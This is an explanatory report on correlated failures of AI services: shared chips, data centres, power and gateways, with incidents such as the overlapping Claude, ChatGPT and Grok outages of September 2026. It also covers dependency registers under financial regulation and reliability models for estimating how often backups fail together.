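# Hardware diversity and operational segmentation as defences against correlated AI failure

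## Correlated failure and two ways to limit it

Correlated failure means that several systems fail at the same time, or on the same inputs, more often than they would if their failures were independent. AI services are prone to it because services that look separate often share chips, software, data centres or a model. Operators can limit it in two broad ways. Heterogeneity means deliberately using different hardware, models, vendors or update channels (the routes by which new software, settings or models reach running machines) for the same job. Segmentation leaves the hardware as it is and divides the service so that a fault or change reaches only part of it at a time.

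The usual way to cope with unreliable machines is to keep spare copies, which works well as long as the copies fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a service has ten copies, and each is down for one hour in a hundred because of unrelated faults such as a broken fan or a loose cable. The chance that all ten are down in the same hour is one in a hundred billion billion, which is small enough to ignore. Now suppose that all ten fetch their settings from a single configuration service, which is down for one hour in a thousand. Whenever it is down, all ten copies are down too, and adding more copies that depend on it would not help.

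The configuration service is a common cause, meaning one fault or event that makes several systems fail. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues wrote in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that redundancy in computer networks protects cheaply against random faults, but that adding computers with the same vulnerability does not help if an attack can reach them all. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this point to financial firms that run many AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions by itself). It puts the correlation between failures of agents on the same base model near one. A firm should therefore add up its agents' possible losses with no discount for having many of them.

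### The layers of the serving stack

The serving stack is everything between a request and its answer. Two services that share any layer of it can both fail if that layer does.

| Layer | What it does | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Supplies power, cooling and network connections | A power cut stops every machine in the building |
| Accelerator (a chip built for AI computation) | Does the model's arithmetic | A defective chip returns a wrong number and reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption |
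| Driver and host operating system | Let programs use the chip and the network | An automatic update cuts the server off from the network |
| Compiler | Translates the model's code into instructions for one kind of chip | A speed optimisation changes the result |
| Serving software | Groups requests into batches, runs the model and picks each next word | A wrong setting garbles the output |
| Model weights | Hold the learned numbers that determine the answer | Training leaves an error in them, and every copy repeats it |
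| Request routing | Sends each request to a machine | Requests go to servers meant for other work |

The control plane, the software that configures the machines and schedules and routes work to them, spans all these layers. On 4 March 2026 an internal scheduling system at OpenAI carried out a large batch of queued infrastructure actions all at once. OpenAI (2026) reported that this cut available capacity for about half an hour, and that requests to several models slowed or failed at the same time.

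The product that a company builds around its model sits above the stack and includes default settings, standing instructions and the handling of earlier conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about the company's coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes to this layer. Engineers first lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. Finally, an instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of the code. The layers underneath worked normally throughout, so using different chips would not have prevented any of the three problems.

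### Four kinds of failure

In an outage, requests fail or time out. In June 2025, a routine daily update to the operating system on OpenAI's GPU servers restarted the program that manages their network connections. The restart conflicted with other networking software and deleted the servers' network routes. OpenAI put the peak error rate at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Alarms went off at once, but repair took much longer because engineers had no quick tool for restoring the connections and had to reinstall the affected machines.

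Such disruptions are hard to count exactly. The network-measurement firm Ookla counted six major disruption days for leading AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's model, accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Ookla counted a day when US users' complaints about a service on the site Downdetector exceeded ten times that service's normal daily volume. Use also grew over the same period, and ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) linked the rise in disruptions to wider business adoption and heavier workloads. Comparing each service with its own normal volume removes some of the effect of growth, but probably not all of it.

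Uptime Institute (2026) cited Anthropic's status data showing API availability of around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Compared with Ookla's 39 days, this suggests that most of Claude's disruptions were short, though the two periods only partly overlap. Ookla's total also counts each service separately, so it is evidence that AI services fail often but does not show how often two of them fail on the same day.

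A loss of quality is harder to notice than an outage because the service keeps answering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September 2025. The first sent requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine load-balancing change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a flaw in the compiler for the same chips. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problems, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints prompted the investigation, but at first the company could hardly distinguish them from ordinary feedback.

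A model can behave wrongly or harmfully even when every machine is working as designed. The fault lies in what the model has learned, so every copy has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to all the applications that depend on it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of a new model version that starts to invent answers to one class of prompts. Every business that has deployed the model acquires the defect at the same time. An insurer may be able to absorb one large loss, but it cannot easily price the same loss at all its customers.

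The remaining kind is security compromise, in which an attacker gains control of a system or its data. Geer and colleagues took their examples from the Nimda and Slammer worms, which spread quickly through Windows machines because nearly all of them had the same vulnerabilities. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models, where an exploited vulnerability in a widely used model would affect all the firms that rely on it at once. Accidents strike shared components by chance, but attackers have good reason to look for them, and this difference matters for design.

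### Three triggers

The choice of defence depends on both what users experience and what triggered the failure, and the trigger cannot be inferred from users' experience alone. Most of the incidents above began with a change made by the operator. On 25 July 2026, one such change caused two outages. OpenAI released a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use (OpenAI, 2026). The service could no longer fetch essential user data, logins failed, and ChatGPT, the API and the coding product Codex all produced errors for about 50 minutes. Engineers withdrew the update, but a separate bug kept the deployment system from blocking it properly. An automated process installed it again, and all three products failed for about another half hour. Although users saw three separate products, all three depended on the same service and update channel.

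An input can also trigger a dormant failure. The input may be a question that the model gets wrong, or a prompt that an attacker has written to get past its safeguards. A high volume of requests can also trigger one. On 10 February 2026, demand for one of OpenAI's models exceeded the capacity of the machines serving its paying customers, and errors rose for about 105 minutes. OpenAI had earlier moved some of the serving capacity elsewhere, and capacity had not fully recovered, so there was too little to spare for that morning's traffic.

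Outside events begin beyond the operator's control. One kind is military action. *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (Belson, 2026), written for the network company Cloudflare, records that military action affected large cloud companies' infrastructure in the Middle East in early 2026. Another kind is a mistake by another company. In one such mistake, on 23 July 2026, the maintenance system of one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers extended a routine job to more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. After a first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on in more regions and dropped traffic there. Service was disrupted on and off for almost seven hours.

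For the provider, this was an ordinary change. OpenAI had no say in how the provider released it and could not undo it (OpenAI, 2026). Its engineers could shift traffic away from the region but otherwise depended on the provider. Whether something counts as a change or an outside event therefore depends on the operator, and the practical test is whether that operator can slow it down or reverse it.

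### What each defence does

Heterogeneity is meant to prevent every system from having the same fault. Segmentation limits how much a fault can affect before someone stops it, even if every system has the fault or soon will.

Suppose a company runs the same model weights on Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, with half of its traffic on each. If a bug in the GPU driver crashes the GPUs, the TPUs keep running because they use a different driver. The company can then move the interrupted requests to the TPUs (called failover), provided they have enough spare capacity. Errors in the weights, however, affect both kinds of chip. If a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the model might accept the false premise and explain the award at length, although he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. A user whose request goes to the other kind of chip would get the same wrong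 explanation. A second model might do better, but this is uncertain. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company.

Suppose instead that the company has only GPUs, but has divided the service into ten cells, self-contained copies that each handle a fixed share of users. It installs the new driver in one cell first, using that cell as a canary, a small part of the service that receives a change before the rest. The bug takes down a tenth of the service, while the other nine cells keep running on the old driver. The ten cells do little against the Einstein question, because they all hold the same weights and users in any cell may ask it. Segmentation would help only if the mistake came with a new model version that had so far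 reached a single cell.

The two defences also differ in whether they depend on somebody noticing the fault. The TPUs in the example survive the driver bug even if nobody notices it, but cells and canaries contain a bad change only if somebody recognises it as bad before it is released more widely. That is easy with a crash and difficult with a slight decline in quality. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small canary groups in August 2025, but the three bugs still got through because its tests did not detect the harm. Heterogeneity did help. The company served Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs as well as on TPUs, and the two TPU faults stayed on its TPU servers. But the variety also slowed the diagnosis, because the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports confusing.

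### Earlier work on diversity and monoculture

In the 1970s, long before anyone served AI models, engineers began building software in several versions to guard against common causes of failure. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) traces the practice to two proposals. With recovery blocks, a program checks its own result and switches to a differently written spare when the check fails. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and a vote decides the output. *N-Version Programming* credits the technique to Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, and adds that John Knight and Nancy Leveson later showed its central assumption, that separate teams make independent mistakes, to be false.

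deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, proposed much the same arrangement for AI models. They borrow a rule from distributed computing by which a group needs 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, so that four models can tolerate one that misbehaves in any way at all. The guarantee lapses if a shared flaw affects two of the four. This is why they recommend models that differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware, training data and, ideally, vendor.

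Security researchers came to diversity by studying its absence. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thought Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word "monoculture" to computing, in 1997. *CyberInsecurity* made the idea widely known in 2003. Windows then accounted for 94% of new consumer operating systems sold in the United States, and the report compared such a population of computers to a region that grows a single crop. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy because of the report. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported Microsoft's announcement that year that it would build code-scrambling into Windows Vista to make it more resilient to viruses and worms. A single vendor can therefore supply some diversity itself.

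*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong, whereas all the work above assumes that the harm comes from failures. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the second candidate on that ranking, when an independent ranking might have found someone better. The result depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first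 firm's choice is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better candidates in total if neither used it.

The size of the loss is debatable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a tight bound for a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither result transfers directly to AI services, which do not compete for a single candidate, but the incentive does. Each firm acts sensibly in picking the most accurate model on the market. When competitors pick the same one, they acquire a shared dependency that, as *The AI Resilience Gap* observes, no single firm can see on its own.

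## Finding what supposedly separate AI services share

A firm can find out much of what its own AI services share, even though it cannot see which suppliers its competitors use. It needs to check its own services before relying on one as the backup for another. The firm first lists each service, its job and its backup. It then traces each layer of the serving stack to an owner and a location, and marks every entry that a service and its backup share. Finally, it asks its suppliers in writing for any missing information that only they can provide.

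A list of each service's dependencies needs to identify failure domains, which are sets of components that one fault can take down together, such as a building, a power line or a login system. Naming the cloud provider is not specific enough, because Microsoft's Azure runs in dozens of regions and two services that rent from it may not share a single machine. Adding the location is not enough either, since the AWS outage of October 2025 began in one region in Virginia but disrupted services far beyond it.

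### A worked example

Suppose a firm runs its main assistant on Claude, with ChatGPT as the first backup and Grok, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the second. The table shows roughly what the firm could have filled in from public information at the start of September 2026.

| Layer | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Colossus 1 in Memphis; Amazon, Google and Microsoft sites | Azure and other sites | SpaceXAI's Memphis site or sites; others unknown | Claude and Grok share Memphis; ask all three about Azure regions |
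| Accelerator | Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium | Nvidia GPUs, perhaps others | Nvidia GPUs | Shared in part |
| Driver and host operating system | Nvidia's driver on the GPUs | Nvidia's driver on the GPUs | Nvidia's driver on the GPUs | Shared in part; ask when each company updates |
| Compiler | Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's | Nvidia's on the GPUs | Nvidia's on the GPUs | Shared in part |
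| Serving software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ask about common open-source parts |
| Model weights | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | SpaceXAI's | Separate |
| Request routing | Anthropic's, plus any outside gateway | OpenAI's, plus any outside gateway | SpaceXAI's, plus any outside gateway | Ask who runs the gateways |
| Control plane | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ask |

Only the model weights are clearly separate, and even different models can make the same mistakes. Nvidia appears in every column, though Claude runs only partly on its chips. The Memphis entry is the most useful because one accident there could disable both the main service and a backup.

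In May 2026, Anthropic made a deal with SpaceXAI for computing power from the Colossus supercomputer, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), the agreement covered all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre. Epoch AI estimated this at the equivalent of about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 340 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. Anthropic therefore uses chips owned by SpaceXAI, although the two companies compete in the market for AI models.

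Such entries go out of date quickly. TNW's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. It also names Google as a tenant of SpaceX. A map the firm drew in April would have missed the lease, so each entry needs a date and a source, and the firm needs a way to learn of changes.

Written questions work best when they ask for facts an engineer could look up. For example, the firm could ask a supplier which buildings handled its requests over the past three months, and what share each handled. It could also ask how much of the normal load the other buildings could carry if the largest lost power, and which outside companies a request passes through before it reaches the model. A supplier may refuse to answer some of these questions for commercial or security reasons. The firm should then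 record the layer as possibly shared rather than leave the entry blank, because someone will eventually read a blank as "separate".

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, all three services in the table failed within an hour and a half of each other. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
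|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17 for the first fix; 16:55 for the whole incident | A routing error |

Claude's errors began first, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Anthropic posted at 13:41, 18 minutes later, that it had identified the cause. Pulsetic's copy of its notices, *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), lists several generations of models as affected, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. All but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had recovered by 15:25. Models of different ages and sizes failed together, which suggests a fault in the systems they run on rather than a bad model release.

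The failure affected Grok's website, phone apps and API, as well as the version inside the social network X. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) noted that SpaceXAI's status page listed both its US East and US West APIs as affected. A customer using one as a backup for the other would have gained nothing that morning. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologised to its users and to its "impacted compute partners", whom it did not name.

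ChatGPT and Codex followed 80 minutes after Claude. OpenAI said a routing error began at about 14:43 and that it applied a fix at about 15:17. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's status page then recorded another period of errors. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) shows an incident open from 14:58 to 16:55, for which OpenAI posted no cause.

The length of the overlap depends on which of these times one uses. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. This counts ChatGPT as affected from 14:43 until Claude recovered at 16:16. If one counts only the routing error, the overlap was 34 minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported raised error rates rather than a complete stop, so neither figure means that every request failed.

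The overlap mattered more to customers than its cause. 财联社's *美国AI服务发生大规模“宕机”事件 ChatGPT、Claude、Grok均受影响* (2026) says that Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, reported that trouble at Claude, ChatGPT and Grok had disrupted parts of its service. Duke University offers its staff and students both Claude and OpenAI's models, and notices in Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) show that it had problems with both that day.

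### Why the first explanations failed

Within hours, news sites were looking for a single cause. 9to5Google suggested Azure, because all three companies used it and complaints about it had also risen on Downdetector. Mathrubhumi said more firmly that a suspected Azure problem appeared to be "at the heart of" the outages, and repeated speculation that a regional cluster, a network layer or a login service had failed. Other reports blamed Cloudflare, which many websites place between their visitors and their own servers.

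The evidence for both theories was weak. People who complain on Downdetector may pick whichever company they think is responsible. Complaints on the site also rose for Google's Gemini, but Google announced no outage and CircleID found no matching event in Google Cloud's service history. Microsoft's public Azure dashboard showed no broad incident. Anyone blaming Azure would also have to explain why ChatGPT kept working for 80 minutes after Claude began having problems.

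Cloudflare's status page listed two problems that day, as 财联社 reported. One affected some customers who reached its storage service through their own web addresses, and the other placed some users of its private-connection app in the wrong location. Neither looks capable of stopping three chatbots. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

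Both theories rested on the assumption that a supplier the services shared was the cause. Large AI companies share many suppliers, so almost any simultaneous failure will have several possible causes of this kind. To support one of these, an investigator needs evidence that the supplier failed at the right time and that the services relied on the part that failed.

The Memphis case does much better on this test. SpaceXAI confirmed that the data centre had failed, Anthropic was leasing capacity in the city, and Claude and Grok had problems within minutes of each other. *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a later article by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information, reported that construction work had accidentally affected a power line and that SpaceX had named Anthropic and Google as affected customers. This account is second-hand, and SpaceXAI's public apology named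 no customers. Anthropic never said which infrastructure had failed, and none of the three companies appears to have published a full postmortem. The lease is therefore a known dependency, but the Memphis failure is only a probable cause of Claude's outage.

It is also unclear which building failed. Epoch AI's June entry lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. If Anthropic still had the whole site in September, Grok must have been running on other machines, and a fault that stopped both services must have reached beyond Colossus 1. A damaged power line could have stopped both if it fed more than one building. A map of what the services share would then need separate entries for "Colossus 1" and "Memphis", and the wider Memphis entry would matter more.

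杨 also described how the site became so fragile. SpaceX's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the redundancy that large cloud companies build in, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster. Staff had wide freedom to buy equipment, and the resulting mix of specifications made the sites less stable. Unplanned variety does not protect a service as deliberate heterogeneity can. New managers have since started adding backup power and cooling and testing sites more fully before opening them.

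No public evidence links ChatGPT's routing error to Memphis, and the timing could have been a coincidence. ITPro reported that some users on X suggested a domino effect, in which people who could not reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, but OpenAI did not mention a surge. If those users were right, the services failed together because they shared customers, which a map of chips and buildings would not have shown. The same could happen whenever many firms choose the same backup.

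A firm with the table above would have known before September that Grok was a poor backup for Claude and ChatGPT a better one, and could have acted on this without knowing which part of Memphis would fail. On the day, though, ChatGPT also failed for a while, and CircleID pointed out that separate failures at the same time can hurt such a firm about as much as a single shared one.

### What a change of chip leaves in place

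Buying from a second chip company removes some shared dependencies but not those deeper in the supply chain. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators but do not manufacture them. All four rely mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). The market-research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of global foundry revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher.

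The finished processor is then joined to its memory on a common base, a step known as advanced packaging. TSMC dominates this too, with a process called CoWoS. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2026, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs, so a firm that moves from Nvidia chips to TPUs still relies on the same packaging capacity.

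Accelerators of all four families use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three companies supply this memory. Counterpoint Research estimates that SK Hynix shipped 62% of it in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. A few accelerators avoid some of these suppliers. The first chip from the American company Groq was made by a different foundry, GlobalFoundries, and kept its working memory on the processor itself. Huawei's Ascend chips depend largely on Chinese manufacturing.

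If TSMC stopped production, chips already running would keep working. The stoppage would delay replacements and new capacity, so its effects would build up over months, mainly as a shortage of the spare machines that failover needs. A hidden defect in a batch of memory would matter sooner, because it could be present in accelerators from several companies at once. For most firms, the foundry is worth mapping as a risk to future supply, but sharing one is little indication of whether two services will fail in the same hour.

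A single power fault can affect many data centres within seconds. In July 2026 a power line failed near Washington, in the territory of PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. Data centres in Northern Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world, switched to backup power. *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that about 3.1 gigawatts of demand disappeared from the grid in roughly 30 seconds. The surplus peaked at 3.49 gigawatts, and the grid took another 11 minutes to settle. *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (TechNews, 2026) puts the lost demand at about 3% of PJM's total and attributes the loss to protective systems that all switched over together.

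Lights flickered across the region, but there was no blackout, and the backup supplies evidently worked. The event still shows that the make of chip matters little at this level, because many buildings responded to one broken line in the same way at nearly the same moment. Two AI services in Northern Virginia could run on different chips, in buildings with different owners, and still depend on backup power in the same minute. PJM had a similar event two years earlier.

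On-site generators reduce dependence on the grid but add other dependencies, such as fuel supply. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power SpaceXAI's expansion and have led to fights over permits and pollution. A complete entry for power therefore lists the grid connection, the generators and their fuel supply, and how long the site can run on each.

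Network gateways are the last dependency of this kind. Cloudflare checks visitors' requests for signs of an attack before passing them on. Roughly a fifth of all websites use it, and its outage in November 2025 blocked access to both ChatGPT and Claude while their models were still working. It therefore belongs on the map, even though it was not at fault in September 2026. Many firms also send all their AI requests through a gateway of their own, which picks a model and switches to another if the first one fails. If the gateway itself fails, the firm loses access to every model behind it.

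### What regulators ask firms to record

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring such records. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a "register of information" on all their contracts for computing services. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm must also record the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service, and each one's position in the supply chain. The register also covers where the supplier holds data, how easily the firm could replace the supplier, and whether the firm has an exit plan.

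National authorities collect the registers, and the EU's supervisory bodies combine them to identify suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It included no company whose main business is building AI models.

The UK instead puts the duty on suppliers. Under its critical third parties regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability. The supplier then has twelve months to map the people, technology and other resources behind each of its important services, including its dependence on other companies. This could reveal deeper dependencies than customers could find by asking, because the supplier knows its own buildings and landlords. But the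 duty applies only after designation, and the map is for regulators rather than customers.

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators in the largest economies, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI in finance. They lacked data and common definitions, which made it hard to measure how far firms depended on the same few AI suppliers.

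Such records can miss shared dependencies, as the Memphis lease shows. If a European bank had used Claude for a critical function in the summer of 2026, its DORA register would have listed the contract with Anthropic, or with the cloud company that resold the model. It would have listed SpaceXAI only if the bank had learned of the lease and judged that the service depended on it. It would not have listed the power line, because electricity is not a computing service. The register's templates also sort services into broad types, such as software as a service, and have no fields for the chip, driver, compiler or model weights.

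The registers can also miss short leases, because authorities collect them once a year and a 180-day lease can begin and end between two collections. Even an up-to-date entry would not show whether Memphis handled 2% of the bank's requests or half of them, and that share largely determines how much an outage there would disrupt the bank. A bank that wants this information has to secure it in the contract, for example by requiring notice whenever a new site starts to handle more than a tenth of its requests.

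## Estimating how often the backups fail together

A map of shared components shows what could take down a service and its backup at once, but not how often that is likely to happen. The joint failure rate measures how often every system in a group fails at the same time or on the same request. Suppose a firm runs its assistant on one platform and keeps a second as the backup, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both will be down 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. The actual joint failure rate is usually a good deal higher.

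### A fixed share of common causes

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model from reliability engineering. In this model, a fixed share, β, of each system's failures comes from common causes that stop every system in the group, and the rest are independent.

If β is 10%, common causes account for 0.1 percentage points of each platform's 1% downtime, and its own faults account for the other 0.9. Both platforms are down together 0.1% of the time from common causes and 0.9% of 0.9% of the time from separate faults that happen to overlap. The total is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent failures. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β and adds a third platform that is also down 1% of the time.

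| β | Two platforms, both down | Per year | Three platforms, all down, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.010% | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 0.020% | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 30% | 0.305% | 26.7 hours | 26.3 hours |

A third platform would nearly eliminate joint downtime if failures were independent, but with a β of 10% it saves about 40 minutes a year, because it does not remove the common causes. A firm in that position would gain more from removing one shared dependency than from paying for another backup.

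Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit the beta factor to Fleming and note that it is still the default in the safety standard IEC 61508. They give 1% to 10% as typical for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Two AI services in the same data centre share at least their environment, so 10% is not a pessimistic guess for them.

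Engineers who have no failure data sometimes estimate β by scoring the system. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a scheme by Humphreys in which an assessor grades eight features from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. A system graded A on every feature has a β of 0.3, and one graded E on every feature has a β of 0.001. An AI operator could use the same procedure, but the points reflect judgements about other kinds of equipment.

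The beta-factor model cannot represent a fault that stops two platforms out of three. The alpha-factor model can, because it records the share of failure events in which exactly one, two, three or more components fail. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such shares for American nuclear plants. For one group of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of all failure events disabled exactly two pumps, compared with 3.5% of events with environmental causes, such as heat or debris. A single β for two AI platforms would average out similar differences, so it makes sense to estimate power faults, network faults and bad releases separately where there are enough incidents.

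### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Systems that share no components can still fail together because they receive the same requests. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985). Their model of N-version programming starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others.

Write θ(x) for the difficulty of an input x. This is the probability that a version fails on x, if one picks the version at random from all those that a development process might have produced. Now let two teams build a version each, with no contact between them. On any one input, the two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The joint failure rate is the average of this square over all the inputs the system receives, with common inputs counting for more. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average,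 and the gap between them is the variance:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the estimate that assumes the backups fail independently. The variance is how much too low that estimate is, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a service receives just two inputs, equally often: a column of figures to add up and a contract to summarise. A typical version fails on the figures 10% of the time and on the contract 30% of the time, so it fails 20% of the time overall. If two versions failed independently, they would both fail 4% of the time (20% of 20%). But they both fail on 1% of attempts at the figures (10% of 10%) and 9% of attempts at the contract (30% of 30%), which averages 5%. The extra percentage point is the variance in the failure rate between the two inputs. When one version has failed, the request was probably the contract,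 so the chance that the other has also failed rises from 20% to 25%.

The gap between the independence estimate and the true rate of joint failure becomes much larger when failures are concentrated on a few rare inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a contrived example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and a single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, so adding the second version prevents only around a third of the failures.

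The same algebra applies to outages when the "inputs" are operating conditions. If one hour in twenty is a peak hour in which each platform has a 20% chance of being down, and neither fails at other times, each is down 1% of the time. But both are down in 0.2% of hours, twenty times the rate expected if failures were independent, even if the platforms share no supplier or component. Busy hours alone could therefore cause more joint outages than a β of 10%.

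### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If one team has to work by method A and the other by method B, perhaps with different programming languages or tests, each method has its own difficulty function. On input x, both versions fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

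joint failure rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so joint failures can be rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. In the table, the first system fails on 10% of the figures and 30% of the contracts, as before. Each possible partner has the same overall failure rate, 20%.

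| Partner's failures on the figures | Partner's failures on the contract | Covariance | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | +1 point | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 30% | 10% | −1 point | 3% |

Few firms will find two systems that fail together less often than independent systems would. Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated a negative covariance from an experiment in which researchers had planted the errors deliberately, but the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment gave a positive value.

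A mixture is still a reasonable bet when two methods are equally reliable. The joint failure rate of an A and B pair cannot exceed the average of the rates for two As and two Bs, because (θA − θB)² is never negative. But if B is much worse than A, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two As. A partner that failed on 60% of the figures and 20% of the contracts would have a very different pattern of errors from the first system, yet the pair would fail together 6% of the time, compared with 5% for two systems built by method A.

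All these results assume that one working system is enough and that something reliably selects it. This is reasonable for outages, because a request that times out can trigger a switch to the backup. A wrong answer triggers a switch only if somebody notices it, so the joint failure rate is the lowest rate of wrong answers a firm could achieve.

A majority vote can pick an answer when nobody knows which is right, but diversity can make the vote worse. Littlewood and colleagues note that three versions built by different methods may produce more wrong majorities than three built by one method, even when all are equally reliable on average. Two weak members can also outvote a strong one. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) combined 14 image classifiers into all 364 possible groups of three. With majority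 voting, the vast majority of the groups were less accurate than their best member.

### The effective number of systems

For larger groups, one can summarise the dependence as an effective number of independent systems. Give each system the value 1 when it fails and 0 when it works. Suppose there are N systems with the same failure rate, and every pair has the same correlation r. The effective number is then

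N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

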